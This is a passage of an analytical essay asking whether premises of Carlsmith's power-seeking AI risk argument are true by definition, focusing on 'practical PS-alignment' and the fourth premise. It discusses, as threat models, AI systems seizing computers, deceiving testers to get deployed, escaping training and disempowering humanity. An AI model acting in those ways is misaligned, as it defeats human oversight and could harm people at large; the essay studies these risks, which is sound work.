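# Whether premises of power-seeking AI risk arguments become true by definition

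## What is the power-seeking argument, and when is a premise true by definition?

The power-seeking argument holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity, because some AI systems would try to gain power that nobody meant them to have, and would succeed. It is one of the main arguments in the study of existential risks, which are events that could destroy or drastically reduce humanity's long-term potential. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the debate, divides the argument into four questions: why an AI system might seek power, why it might succeed, why its success would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and release such a system.

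The most explicit version of the argument is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six numbered premises, and Carlsmith gives a probability for each. Laying the argument out this way makes it easier to see where it needs evidence, but also makes it depend on terms that Carlsmith had to define. This raises the suspicion that a premise might look like a finding about AI but be true only because a definition already contains what the premise is supposed to establish.

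### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| | Premise in plain words | Credence, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that plan towards objectives, and that understand what having power would do. | 65% | 65% |
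| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives. | 65% | 14% |
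| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

"High-impact" in the fourth premise means, roughly, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, counting all such systems together.

The numbers are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The 40% beside the fifth premise is Carlsmith's credence that the power-seeking would grow that far if the first four premises hold. His credence that it will happen at all is much lower. Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that every premise is true, about 5%.

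Carlsmith based his figure for the first premise on forecasts of AI progress. His doubt about the second came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them planning in the relevant sense, will perform most tasks. He was torn on the third because he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation, but thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it in the situations that systems actually meet. He did not put the fourth higher because smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. For the fifth, he pointed to the gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent loss of human power. He said he had given little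 thought to the sixth.

These figures are out of date, and Carlsmith held them loosely even in 2021. When he put low and high estimates into the same calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also treated the 5% as a floor, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance through a system too limited to meet the description in the first. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so a reader cannot tell which premises he had come to think more likely. He later announced a shorter version of the argument in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). In 2024 Bales and colleagues still cited more than 10% as his estimate, and it appears to be the last one he has published.

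### The terms that Carlsmith defined

The first premise is about APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the surrounding world.

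An APS system must have all three properties. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A thermostat does not plan at all. Writing an excellent business plan when a user asks for one does not by itself make a language model an agentic planner. The model would have to form plans in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives.

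Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour "misaligned" only if its designers did not intend it and it comes from problems with the system's objectives. For example, a system designed to make money on the stock market might buy a share in the false belief that the price will rise, and lose money. Its designers did not intend the loss, but the system was trying to do what they wanted, so this is a failure of competence and not misaligned behaviour. Carlsmith compares a failure of competence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems, and relies on the intuitive difference.

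Misaligned behaviour can do great harm without threatening humanity's future. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system controls an electrical grid that its designers want to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to work out how to serve the town it supplies better, or resist when engineers come to take it off the grid. Doing such things would be misaligned power-seeking, which means active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. By power Carlsmith means, loosely, the sort of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Whether flawed objectives tend to lead to power-seeking is a separate question. It is the subject of the instrumental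 convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means.

A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for "power-seeking") if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it shows none on any input it will in fact receive. "Input" here means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as the text a user types to a chatbot. It does not include tampering with the inside of the system, because, as Carlsmith notes, a soldier can be loyal without being able to withstand every kind of brain surgery.

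In symbols, let M(s, x) mean that system s engages in misaligned power-seeking on input x. Then:

- s is fully PS-aligned if M(s, x) is false for every physically possible x;
- s is practically PS-aligned if M(s, x) is false for every x that s will in fact receive;
- s is practically PS-misaligned if M(s, x) is true for at least one x that s will in fact receive.

Suppose the grid controller would seize outside computers only during one rare kind of storm. Such a storm is physically possible, so the controller is not fully PS-aligned. Whether it is practically PS-aligned depends on the weather where it operates. A controller in a calm region could be practically PS-aligned, while an identical one on a stormy coast could be practically PS-misaligned.

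### What it is for a sentence to be true by definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the standard illustration with the sentences "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich". To find out whether the second is true, someone has to look into pediatricians' incomes. Anyone who knows that a pediatrician is a doctor who specialises in children already knows that the first is true, and no survey could count against it. Philosophers call sentences like the first analytic and sentences like the second synthetic.

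A sentence is true by definition if logic alone guarantees it once we replace the defined word with its definition. This test goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "Pediatricians are doctors" becomes "Doctors who specialise in children are doctors", which stays true whatever replaces "doctors", "specialise in" and "children". "Pediatricians are rich" becomes "Doctors who specialise in children are rich", which could be false.

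The same procedure works on Carlsmith's vocabulary. With the definitions written out, the sentence "Every fully PS-aligned system is practically PS-aligned" becomes the claim that a system which never seeks power in a misaligned way on any physically possible input also never does so on the inputs it will in fact receive. Every input a system receives is physically possible, so the claim must be true, and there is no need to test systems to confirm it.

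A sentence that is true by definition cannot show that anything fits the definition. "Pediatricians are doctors" would remain true in a country with no pediatricians. Likewise, APS systems have strategic awareness by definition, but that doesn't establish that anyone will be able to build one by 2070, which Carlsmith gave a probability of only 65%. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. "APS systems understand what power would do for them" can be a reminder of what the label means, but it can also be read as a claim about existing machines, which someone would have to check by examining them.

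The kind of definition also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes stipulative definitions, which give a term a meaning regardless of how people used it before, from descriptive ones, which aim to fit existing usage. For example, it stipulates that the invented word "raimex" means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given that definition, "raimexes are rational" is certain, and it would be pointless to object that the word means something else. A descriptive definition, such as a dictionary entry, can be wrong because speakers may not use the word that way. Explication, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it, falls between the two, since a writer keeps the central uses of a familiar word and revises the rest for some purpose.

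"APS system" and "practically PS-aligned" are stipulated terms, but other terms in the argument are familiar words with adjusted meanings, such as "incentives" in the second premise. Carlsmith uses this word so broadly that if people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, there are "incentives" to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. Similarly, there can be strong incentives to build APS systems even if nobody wants the planning or the awareness for its own sake, provided that useful systems are cheapest to make that way. This usage is legitimate, and Carlsmith warns the reader about it. But his 80% applies to the broad sense, so a reader who assumes the ordinary sense is judging a different and stronger claim.

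### Quine's objection

Many philosophers doubt that there is a real distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences, largely because of W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine accepted that "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic once "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", but he asked how anyone knows that the two expressions mean the same. A dictionary cannot settle this, because its author only records how people already speak. Quine also considered the test that two expressions mean the same if swapping one for the other never makes a true sentence false. He argued that this test is strong enough only in a language that contains the word "necessarily", and that understanding "necessarily" in the required way already involves understanding "analytic", which makes the explanation circular. He further argued that evidence bears on whole bodies of belief and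 never on single sentences, so people could in principle give up any sentence. Paul Grice and Peter Strawson answered that speakers agree too readily about such examples for the distinction to have no basis, and the dispute continues.

It matters little who is right when checking one argument against its own definitions. Quine made an exception for terms that a writer introduces expressly as abbreviations, which he called "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". "APS system" is such an abbreviation. The exception has puzzled his readers, and Grice and Strawson thought that, taken seriously, it made his position incoherent. Gillian Russell (2014), in *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, suggests a way out. For Quine, being a definition was a passing fact about a sentence's history. If Newton had introduced "force equals mass times acceleration" as a definition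 of force, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later physicists would still have kept it or dropped it along with the rest of the theory. Abbreviations therefore could not give Quine's opponents the lasting class of truths they wanted, one that would explain why mathematics is certain.

To decide whether a premise is true by definition here, it is enough to check whether it follows from the earlier premises once Carlsmith's own definitions replace his terms. If he or someone else changes the definitions, the check has to be repeated, as Quine would have expected. Quine's doubt still partly applies to words such as "power" and "agent". Their meaning depends partly on ordinary usage, so it may be unclear where the definition stops and a belief about the world begins.

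### Three different charges

People who say that a premise is "true by definition", or that an argument assumes what it should prove, may be making any of three objections, each of which calls for a different response.

In the simplest case, definitions alone make the whole premise true. Suppose someone argues that a town has a pediatrician, that all pediatricians are doctors, and that the town therefore has a doctor. The second premise is true but adds no information about the town, so any evidence has to support the first. In a chain of conditional probabilities such as Carlsmith's, a premise that follows by definition from the earlier ones should have a probability of 100%, because a lower number would reduce the probability of the conclusion for no reason. Carlsmith gave none of his premises 100%, so he evidently considered each of them uncertain even given the earlier ones. The fourth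 is the most open to the charge of being true by definition, since much of its wording repeats the definition of practical PS-misalignment.

Definitions often settle only part of a premise. In "Every pediatrician in town is a doctor with ten years of practice," the definition of "pediatrician" guarantees that each one is a doctor, but we would have to check the town's records to learn whether each has practiced for ten years. The part that definitions leave open is the premise's empirical content, and readers may become too confident in it because the other part is certain. The claim that APS systems could threaten human control carries this risk. APS systems are defined as outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, so part of the claim is true by definition. Carlsmith chose this condition to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, but he set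 a low threshold and noted that it admits some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. How dangerous APS systems would be is therefore an empirical question, which the definition of "advanced capability" does not settle.

The remaining charge is equivocation, in which a word changes meaning across two or more premises. For example, doctors may prescribe drugs, and anyone with a doctorate in history is a doctor, so anyone with a doctorate in history may prescribe drugs. Each premise is true in one sense of "doctor", but no single sense makes both true. Unlike the other two faults, equivocation makes an argument invalid, whereas a premise that is true by definition leaves it valid. One can test for equivocation by rereading every premise with the same meaning of the word.

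Bales and colleagues report that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have made this kind of complaint about a related argument for AI risk. That argument uses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Müller and Cannon accept that this may be true if intelligence means skill at finding means to given ends. But they argue that AI would endanger humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, and that the thesis is false in this sense. Bales and colleagues are not convinced, since many people in history were generally intelligent by any ordinary standard and threatened large parts of humanity without first rethinking their aims.

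That reply accepts the richer sense of "intelligence" and disputes what Müller and Cannon say about it. Another possible reply is that the argument never needed the richer sense. Carlsmith's version can be defended this way because its premises are about tasks, plans and models of the world, and none of them depends on how intelligent a system is in general. But "power", "objectives" and "misaligned" recur across its premises, so a reader has to check that each term keeps the same meaning throughout.

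## Does the definition of practical alignment settle the fourth premise in advance?

The definition of practical PS-misalignment settles only part of Carlsmith's fourth premise, that some deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways. The premise is worded much like the definition, and the third premise already introduces systems that would fit the definition if deployed, so it is reasonable to ask whether the fourth adds anything. The definition guarantees that such a system will seek power once deployed, but not that anyone will build or deploy one, or that the damage will exceed $1 trillion.

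### The step that follows by logic

As before, M(s, x) means that system s engages in misaligned power-seeking on input x. Let D(s) mean that someone deploys s, R(s, x) that s receives input x after deployment, and P(s) that s is practically PS-misaligned in deployment. Carlsmith uses "deployment" for the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if it only gives instructions that people follow. The derivation is as follows.

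1. By definition, P(s) is true if and only if D(s) is true and there is at least one input x for which R(s, x) and M(s, x) are both true.
2. Suppose that P(s) is true of some particular system, such as the controller of an electrical grid.
3. Then there is an input, perhaps the data from a rare kind of storm, that the controller receives after deployment and on which it engages in misaligned power-seeking.
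4. Therefore the controller seeks power in ways that its designers did not intend.

To call a deployed system practically PS-misaligned is to say that it will receive an input on which it seeks power in unintended ways. "Deployed systems that are practically PS-misaligned seek power" is therefore true by definition, like "Pediatricians are doctors". If engineers followed a system with this label through its whole working life and established that it never sought power, they would have shown that the label did not apply to it, and the sentence would still be true.

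The third premise is about what systems would do, so connecting it to the fourth requires more notation. Let W(s) mean that if s were deployed, it would receive at least one input on which it would engage in misaligned power-seeking. If W(s) and D(s) are both true, then s engages in misaligned power-seeking. Anyone who grants that a system described in the third premise has been deployed therefore needs no further evidence that it will seek power.

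Carlsmith himself treats the step this way. Reviewing his report for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner (2021) suggested in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that it would not be very hard to tell one AI system to fight another that had gone wrong. Carlsmith replied in the review that a PS-misaligned system will, "by hypothesis", try to grab power on some inputs, so whoever wants it to fight on their side must first control its opportunities and incentives. He offered no evidence that the system would try to grab power, because that follows from the meaning of the label. The appendix to his report also supports this reading. It compresses the six premises into three, and the last goes directly from deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems to the disempowerment of humanity, with no separate step on whether those systems seek power.

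All of this depends on the prefix "PS". In the report's abstract, Carlsmith shortens the fourth premise to "some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". Without the prefix, even the grid controller that neglects one of its two towns counts as misaligned, and it may never seek power, so the shortened premise could turn out false. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the argument in this way. It defines misalignment as a system having developed goals that conflict with human goals, and it treats the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power as a separate premise. Hadshar therefore reviewed the evidence for that claim separately, and found that it consisted mostly of conceptual arguments and formal proofs, with few observations. Readers of Carlsmith's full version still need this evidence, but they need it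 earlier, when judging how hard it is to build a system that would not seek power.

### Why the third premise says "if deployed"

Taken literally, the definition of practical PS-alignment covers inputs during testing as well as during use. Carlsmith calls the inputs on which a system seeks power in misaligned ways its "bad inputs", and notes that a system can receive one before or after deployment. Suppose testers simulate the rare storm, see the grid controller try to take over outside computers, and scrap it. The controller received a bad input, so it was practically PS-misaligned, but nobody deployed it. If every system were like this one, testing would have worked.

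The literal definition also misclassifies some systems that are never switched on. Suppose a company builds an identical controller but runs out of money before switching it on. This controller never receives a bad input, so it counts as practically PS-aligned, although it would have seized computers during the first bad storm. By that standard, a developer could easily make an aligned system by building any system and never switching it on. The third premise would then be false for a reason that has nothing to do with AI safety.

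The words "if deployed" remove both problems, because they refer to the inputs a system would meet in use, whether or not it is ever deployed. Carlsmith includes them in both of his full statements of the third premise. When discussing the decisions of companies and governments, he explains that if a system is practically PS-misaligned, then "if deployed, it will hit bad inputs", and adds that it may already have hit them.

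Carlsmith allows for "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a training environment and gains influence in the outside world without anyone having released it. He notes that such a system might never have been attractive to deploy, in which case his six premises would not cover any catastrophe it caused.

### What a true third premise leaves open

The third premise only compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, and such a comparison can be true even if nobody builds either. For example, a bridge across the Atlantic would be much harder to build than one across the English Channel, and neither exists.

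One claim does not follow from another if there is a consistent case in which the first is false and the second is true. The table gives three such cases, in which the fourth premise is false, and then one in which it is true. The third premise could be true in all four.

| What happens | Does anyone deploy a practically PS-misaligned system? | Total damage | Fourth premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find the flaw in every such system during testing and scrap it. | No | None | False |
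| A deployed system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and its operators shut it down. | Yes | Negligible | False |
| Many deployed systems seek power, and the damage is about that of the Chernobyl disaster. | Yes | About $770 billion | False |
| Two thousand deployed systems each cause $1 billion of damage. | Yes | $2 trillion | True |

Carlsmith devotes a section of his report to the difference between whether a system is hard to make safe and whether people use it. He writes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than constant plane crashes. Likewise, if it were hard to give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, the likely result would be a struggling robot industry, not homes full of robots that kill the family cat.

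People tend to deploy what attracts them, but the words "superficially attractive to deploy" do not guarantee that they will, so Carlsmith has to argue for it. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and get them to design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful and would take power if they could. Carlsmith expects that during a pandemic, or with billions of dollars at stake, somebody would use their abilities in ways that gave the chimpanzees influence outside the laboratory, even if everyone knew the risk. This is a prediction about human behavior, and evidence about it would have to come from history.

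A system can also seek power without causing $1 trillion of damage. Misaligned power-seeking consists of efforts, which can fail, and even successful efforts may do little harm. Carlsmith borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a robotic police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise continues to obey human instructions. A system seeking more power would have to overcome obstacles that the definition does not mention. If it tried to hack into other computers, for instance, its success would depend on the computer security of the time, which other AI systems may have improved.

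The definition also sets no minimum for how often a system must seek power, since a single input is enough. Suppose a system has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of making a misaligned attempt to gain power on each input. After a billion inputs, the probability of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. After ten billion, it is above 99.99%. A widely used system could therefore be practically PS-misaligned because of one attempt that its operators stopped within a minute. This makes it easier for a system to meet the definition, but it also makes the label alone a poor guide to damage.

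### Where Carlsmith's own doubt lies

The fourth premise therefore has two parts that the definition does not settle. One is that somebody deploys at least one APS system that is practically PS-misaligned in use. The other is that the misaligned power-seeking of all such systems together causes more than $1 trillion of damage. Given the first three premises, the probabilities are related as follows:

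P(fourth premise) = P(deployment) × P(impact, given deployment) = 65%.

The formula has no third factor for the probability that deployed PS-misaligned systems seek power, because that factor is 100%. Carlsmith gives only the product, 65%, so each factor must be at least 65%, and if they were equal each would be about 81%. Someone who thinks that at least one careless company is bound to deploy such a system would attribute nearly all of the remaining 35% to doubt about the damage.

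Carlsmith's three reasons for that 35% provide a check on this analysis. If the fourth premise were implicitly about whether misaligned systems seek power, some of his doubt should be about that.

He expects a good number of what he calls warning shots, in which people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking in comparatively weak systems. The fourth premise is true only if the response to these warnings is inadequate. A better response could keep dangerous systems out of use, or limit the harm from those already in use. He gives several reasons why the response might fall short. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies the developers can detect. More capable systems may also be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so the warnings could become rarer while the underlying problem remained. And some developers may carry on regardless, much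 as carbon emissions continued to rise long after scientists agreed on the danger. All of this assumes that misaligned systems seek power, since a warning shot is by definition a case of misaligned power-seeking.

His next reason is that practically PS-misaligned systems may have limited abilities or short time horizons. A system that cares only about the next hour gains little from money or computers that would become useful next year. Such limits could also stop a system from seeking power at all, but that would make it practically PS-aligned and so count against the third premise. In explaining the 35%, Carlsmith is referring to systems that seek power but cause less damage because of their limits.

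The remaining reason is that companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid failures costing trillions of dollars. Carlsmith mentions market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others. Elsewhere in his report, he gives the example of Boeing, which bore about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions in cancelled orders after the 737 MAX crashes. A loss of $1 trillion would be fifty times Boeing's direct costs.

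None of these reasons involves doubt that practically PS-misaligned systems would seek power, and neither do Carlsmith's reasons in favour of the premise. He cites the number of developers and how much they differ in caution, the poor record of international cooperation on climate change, and the pressure that careless developers put on careful ones. These are claims about people and institutions, and one can test them against the history of other dangerous technologies.

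In Aschenbrenner's review, he as critic and Carlsmith as defender disagreed over the same open matters. Aschenbrenner thought misaligned AI systems would do much less harm than the report suggested, because other powerful agents would keep them in check, as they do with misaligned states and with companies such as Amazon. He argued that specialised AI systems could defend against hacking and that, if all else failed, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips. Carlsmith replied that planning systems with strategic awareness might well outcompete the specialised defenders, and that running a system takes far less computing power than training it, so a blockade might come too late. He added that if nobody knew how to build PS-aligned systems, everyone who built APS systems would be building misaligned ones, and humans might have few reliable allies among them. Both men were mainly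 concerned with the permanent loss of human power, the subject of the fifth premise, but whatever keeps misaligned systems in check would also reduce the damage that counts towards the fourth.

### A stronger definition of "misaligned"

The charge would be more serious if "misaligned" already meant seeking power with high impact. Suppose we call a system strongly misaligned if, once deployed, it would seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage by doing so. If the third premise used "misaligned" in this sense, any misaligned system in use would do that damage by definition, and the fourth premise would amount to the claim that somebody deploys one.

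Even then, the fourth premise would not be true by definition, because the third premise would still be a comparison of difficulties. Removing the remaining empirical content would require changing the third premise to the claim that people will deploy strongly misaligned systems, which would already contain the fourth premise.

The stronger definition would also make the argument worse. An AI system that stole $1 million to serve its own ends and hid from its operators would count as aligned, because $1 million is much less than $1 trillion. Developers would only have to prevent enormous thefts, so aligned systems would be easier to build and the third premise would be less likely to be true. The doubt about damage would remain, and readers would now have to consider it when judging the third premise.

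Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold is also a total for all systems together. In the last row of the table, two thousand systems cause $1 billion of damage each, which makes his fourth premise true though none of them is strongly misaligned. If the definition instead called a system misaligned whenever the combined damage passed $1 trillion, whether the thieving system was misaligned would depend on what unrelated systems did elsewhere, and its developers could not settle the question by improving their own product.

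### Whether anyone uses the stronger definition

Carlsmith considered a definition of this kind and decided against it. His definition of misaligned behaviour starts from what the designers did not intend, and he explains in a footnote why he did not use "unwanted" instead. That word would cover too much, because people want many things from a system that it is not good enough to provide. He might want the game-playing program AlphaStar to play even better, but its failure to do so does not make it misaligned.

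He writes that "catastrophic" would be too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because a catastrophe need not involve any attempt to gain power, and need not grow in the way that power-seeking can. Earlier in the report, he contrasts power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. It is too narrow because some of the power-seeking that matters is not catastrophic in itself. For example, a system that deceives its testers to get released has not yet harmed anyone. And where many systems have similar amounts of power, each may do limited damage while their combined effect is disastrous. A threshold of $1 trillion for each system fails for this last reason too.

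Carlsmith admits that he cannot draw a rigorous line between problems with objectives and other problems. He says that, if necessary, one could stop talking about alignment and instead discuss unintended behaviour, or "perhaps simply catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source". Someone who followed the second suggestion would be using something close to the stronger definition, and would have to rewrite the third premise to match. Carlsmith does not do this in the six-premise argument.

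Other writers who defend the argument do not include high impact in their definitions of misalignment either. Thorstad's (2026) critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several definitions, none of which mentions power or damage. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Leonard Dung, another philosopher, calls a model misaligned if its goals or values do not match the ones its designers want it to have. Thorstad also quotes Carlsmith, who was still using his original definition in 2025.

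Thorstad objects that the definitions are too weak. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned under them, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. He argues that defenders need "a much stronger sense" of misalignment to support a conclusion about catastrophe, and he suggests two. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it could value achieving some goal so highly that this outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. Neither settles the fourth premise, because both describe only what a system values, and a system with such values could sit unused on a server or try to take power and fail. Thorstad introduces them to ask what evidence there is for expecting such systems. None of the writers he quotes defines misalignment in the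 strong sense, though this leaves open whether defenders move between the weak and strong senses without noticing.

Another of the 2021 reviews comes closer. In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewer restates the argument using the term "misaligned power-granting action", meaning an action that strongly conflicts with what a system's designers or users want and would have a good chance of giving the system substantial power over some humans. This definition does include a good chance of success, but it applies to actions that a system might consider. The reviewer then says only that it may be hard to build a system that refrains from them, which is an empirical claim. Substantial power over some humans could also mean power over a single household, which is far less than $1 trillion of damage would involve.

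The reviewer also proposed defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith did not adopt this definition. One of his reasons was that he had tied "advanced capability" to what brings power in today's world, to allow for a future in which everyone's defences have improved and APS systems do not gain much power. Under the reviewer's definition, a system in that future would no longer be an APS system, because it could not accurately predict that it would gain power. Here, too, Carlsmith left the question of whether systems succeed in gaining power to the premises rather than settling it in a definition.

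### Why define alignment by the inputs a system receives?

Carlsmith could have defined alignment by a system's goals, as Hadshar does, and argued separately that bad goals lead to power-seeking. He instead chose a definition from which power-seeking follows very directly, which may still seem suspicious. He looks at actual inputs because these determine what happens to people. "Ultimately," he writes, "it's practical alignment that we care about." If a controller would seize outside computers only in a storm, and the storm never comes, this disposition harms no one. He still calls full PS-alignment very desirable, because a fully PS-aligned system would be safe even if nobody could predict its inputs, and he regards a system that would seize power in some possible circumstances as a red flag.

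The definition also gives developers more ways to succeed. Carlsmith divides their task into ensuring that a system does not seek power on some set of inputs and ensuring that it receives no inputs from outside that set. The better they do at the first, the less they need the second. They can give the system good objectives, limit its capabilities, or control its circumstances. A system that is expert in one kind of cancer research and knows little about hacking or persuasion has fewer ways to take power. Similarly, people can safely hire a contractor who does not share all their aims by paying for the work, keeping the contractor away from the company's bank account, and relying on the law to deter theft. If such precautions ensure that an AI system never seeks power on the inputs it receives, it is practically PS-aligned, even if its objectives are flawed.

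A stricter standard would have made the argument easier to defend. Carlsmith mentions the "omnipotence test" of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which a system passes only if it would remain safe after suddenly learning every fact and gaining the power to bring about any outcome it chose. Very few systems could be expected to pass, so a premise that passing is difficult would need little support. Carlsmith asks only how a system with its actual abilities responds to the situations it encounters. Testing, restrictions and incentives therefore all count against his third premise if they work, which one would not expect if the definition were designed to guarantee the conclusion.

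The drawback of this definition is that nobody can tell whether a system is practically PS-misaligned by examining the system alone, since the answer may depend on conditions outside it, such as the local weather. Carlsmith acknowledges that practical PS-alignment is harder to reason about in the abstract than full PS-alignment, because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances interact. To know whether a system is practically PS-aligned, developers have to predict the conditions in which people will use it, including conditions that the system itself may help create.

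## Which premise carries the doubt that the definition removes from the fourth?

The third premise, about how hard it is to build safe APS systems, carries the doubt. By definition, practically PS-misaligned systems seek power once deployed, so anyone who doubts that flawed objectives lead to power-seeking has to express that doubt by giving the third premise a low probability. Carlsmith gave it 40%, tied with the fifth premise for the lowest of his six probabilities.

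### What the third premise has to cover

To estimate that one number for the grid controller, a reader has to consider how hard it is to build a controller with the right aim, and whether one with a flawed aim would try to seize outside computers or merely neglect a town. The reader also has to predict which storms the controller will meet, whether testers would notice the danger beforehand, and whether a utility company would want the controller anyway. The estimate also depends partly on how common deception would be, since a controller might behave well during tests in order to get deployed.

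The instrumental convergence hypothesis is about only one of these matters, the step from a flawed aim to seizing computers. Open Philanthropy summarised Carlsmith's version in its questionnaire for reviewers as the claim that if an APS system's planning produces misaligned behaviour on some inputs, that strongly suggests it will also seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs. Carlsmith argues for the hypothesis in his report, but it is not one of the six premises and he does not state a credence for it. Open Philanthropy did not ask reviewers for one either. It asked whether they found his discussion of alignment persuasive, and then for a single probability for the whole third premise.

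Ben Garfinkel, the reviewer who coined the term "misaligned power-granting action", found this awkward. Under the hypothesis, a reader has to ask how likely an APS system is to be misaligned at all, and then how likely a misaligned one is to seek power. Garfinkel preferred to ask directly how likely a system is to be PS-misaligned, and Carlsmith agreed that this might be better. Carlsmith wrote that, in the traditional argument, flawed objectives lead to power-seeking and perfect objectives are hard to achieve, but that developers might be able to concentrate on removing power-seeking tendencies and leave other flaws in place.

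The hypothesis supports the third premise but does not prove it. Even if flawed objectives nearly always led to power-seeking, developers might learn to give systems the right objectives, or catch flawed ones in testing. The premise could also be true even if the hypothesis were false, for instance if training on human behaviour made some systems value power for its own sake.

Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he had deliberately defined planning with strategic awareness so that any system capable of it could recognise an incentive to gain power and act on it. Someone who expects useful AI systems to lack that kind of planning would assign a lower probability to the first or second premise. A system that can plan this way may still not act on the incentive, and that doubt belongs to the third premise.

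### Is the burden hidden or only moved?

Carlsmith's explanation of his 40% for the third premise gives evidence on both sides, but it does show that he counted doubts about power-seeking. He thought it possible that removing many tendencies towards misaligned power-seeking would not be "that hard" by the time anyone could build APS systems, provided that people kept realistic control over what the systems could do and where they operated. He was also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy. A system that pretends to be aligned must care about more than the immediate future, gain enough from being deployed, and escape detection by people who are looking for this behaviour. If a system failed to deceive people, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. These doubts lowered his figure for the third premise, so they still counted after the definition removed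 them from the fourth.

However, the explanation never mentions the instrumental convergence hypothesis, and nobody can work out from the 40% how likely Carlsmith thought it was. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability of the third premise is the product of three others: that flawed objectives are hard to avoid, that they lead to power-seeking on inputs the system will meet, and that the resulting systems still look attractive. One reader might think

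80% × 62.5% × 80% = 40%,

while another thinks

50% × 100% × 80% = 40%.

The two readers give the third premise the same probability but disagree about whether flawed objectives lead to power-seeking. If new research showed that flawed objectives always do, the second reader should change nothing, but the first should raise the third premise to 64%. With Carlsmith's other figures, that would raise the total risk from 5.1% to 8.2%.

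Garfinkel pointed out that you can easily make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but that no sensible method of making trousers would make them explode by accident. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash, which designers have to work hard to prevent. Carlsmith replied that much of the debate assumes that power-seeking is a natural failure for planning systems with strategic awareness. If that assumption is false, he added, "things are really looking up".

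Carlsmith's argument therefore still accounts for the doubt that the definition removes from the fourth premise, but it does so in the probability assigned to another premise. That probability covers so much else that readers cannot see how much of it concerns power-seeking.

### How redefining a word moves probability

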